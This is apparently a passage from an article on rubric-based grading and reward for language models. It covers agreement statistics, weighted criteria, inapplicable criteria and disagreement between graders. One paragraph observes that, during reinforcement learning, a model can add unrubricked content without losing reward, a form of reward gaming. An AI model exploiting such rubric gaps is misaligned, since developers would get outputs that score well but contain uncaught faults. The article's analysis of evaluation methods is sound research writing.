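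High agreement does not rule this out, because two assessors who both skip the check will agree that an answer has no errors. Hosking and colleagues report agreement of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, measured with AC1, which gives higher values than kappa when a label is rare. If two assessors each find errors in 5% of answers and agree on 95% of answers, AC1 is 0.94 but kappa is 0.47.

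The workers also had trouble judging each checklist question separately. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a true statement false. The checklist also affected the overall grades, which followed the errors more closely when workers had just looked for them than when people had not. A developer who wants a grade to reflect accuracy could therefore ask for the checklist first.

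### Rubrics written for each prompt

A general checklist can't cover details specific to one prompt, such as whether an answer mentions the right drug or cites the right law, so many developers write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses human-written rubrics that average 10.4 yes-no criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for science and mathematics problems. Each criterion has a weight, and the weighted total is the reward.

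Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has ten criteria. Answer A meets seven and answer B meets nine, so with equal weights they score 70% and 90%. The total has 11 possible values, which makes it a graded judgement built from pass-fail ones. Now suppose cooling the burn under running water is worth 5 points and the other nine criteria are worth 1 each. A includes this advice and B does not, so A gets 11 of 14 points (79%) and B gets 9 (64%). Changing the weights has reversed the order of the two answers, even though every pass-fail verdict is the same.

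Adding up the verdicts also reduces the effect of mistakes. If two assessors each get a random 10% of criteria wrong, they will agree on 82% of individual criteria, but they will agree on every item of a ten-item checklist only 14% of the time. Their totals will usually still be close, because some of the mistakes cancel out.

This may partly explain the results of *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a Google Research study that compared yes-no rubrics with conventional grades for answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Both experts and non-experts agreed more when they used the rubrics, and took about half the time. The time saving depended on leaving out criteria that did not apply to the case.

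Inapplicable criteria are common. In *RAR^2* (2026), which trains language models on rubric scores from an AI judge, two experts independently marked each criterion for an answer as "pass", "fail" or "drop". They dropped about 13 to 15% of the criteria as inapplicable. An assessor who could choose only "pass" or "fail" would have to judge these arbitrarily, and *SoliReward* criticises forced comparisons for the same reason. The system learned to drop most of the criteria that the experts dropped.

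People also disagree about what belongs in a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three experienced graders of business cases wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 criteria on average. Only 46.7% of score pairs from different graders were within ten percentage points of each other, although this figure covers just ten assignments. Agreement measured on a fixed rubric doesn't capture this disagreement, because the criteria have already been chosen.

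### Qualities missing from the list

A rubric can't penalise a fault that its author did not foresee. If an answer about burns meets all ten criteria and then recommends rubbing butter on the skin, it still scores 100%. An assessor who compared it with another answer, or graded it as a whole, could take the butter into account. This matters more during reinforcement learning, because the language model can add anything the rubric doesn't cover without lowering its reward. A rubric also gives the same score to any two answers that meet every criterion, even if one is much clearer.

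Comparisons can help to find criteria that a rubric is missing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers and looking for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, a model learns to write rubrics from experts' preferences between research reports. Scores based on these rubrics matched 65.7% of preferences on new pairs. The rubrics, or the judge applying them, may still be missing much of what the experts noticed. The researchers regard the 71.4% agreement between individual experts as a practical ceiling, which would mean that the rubrics capture most of what can be predicted. But the scores were compared with the majority vote of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's choice. If the experts' disagreements were independent errors, a perfect scorer would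 match about 92% of the majority votes.
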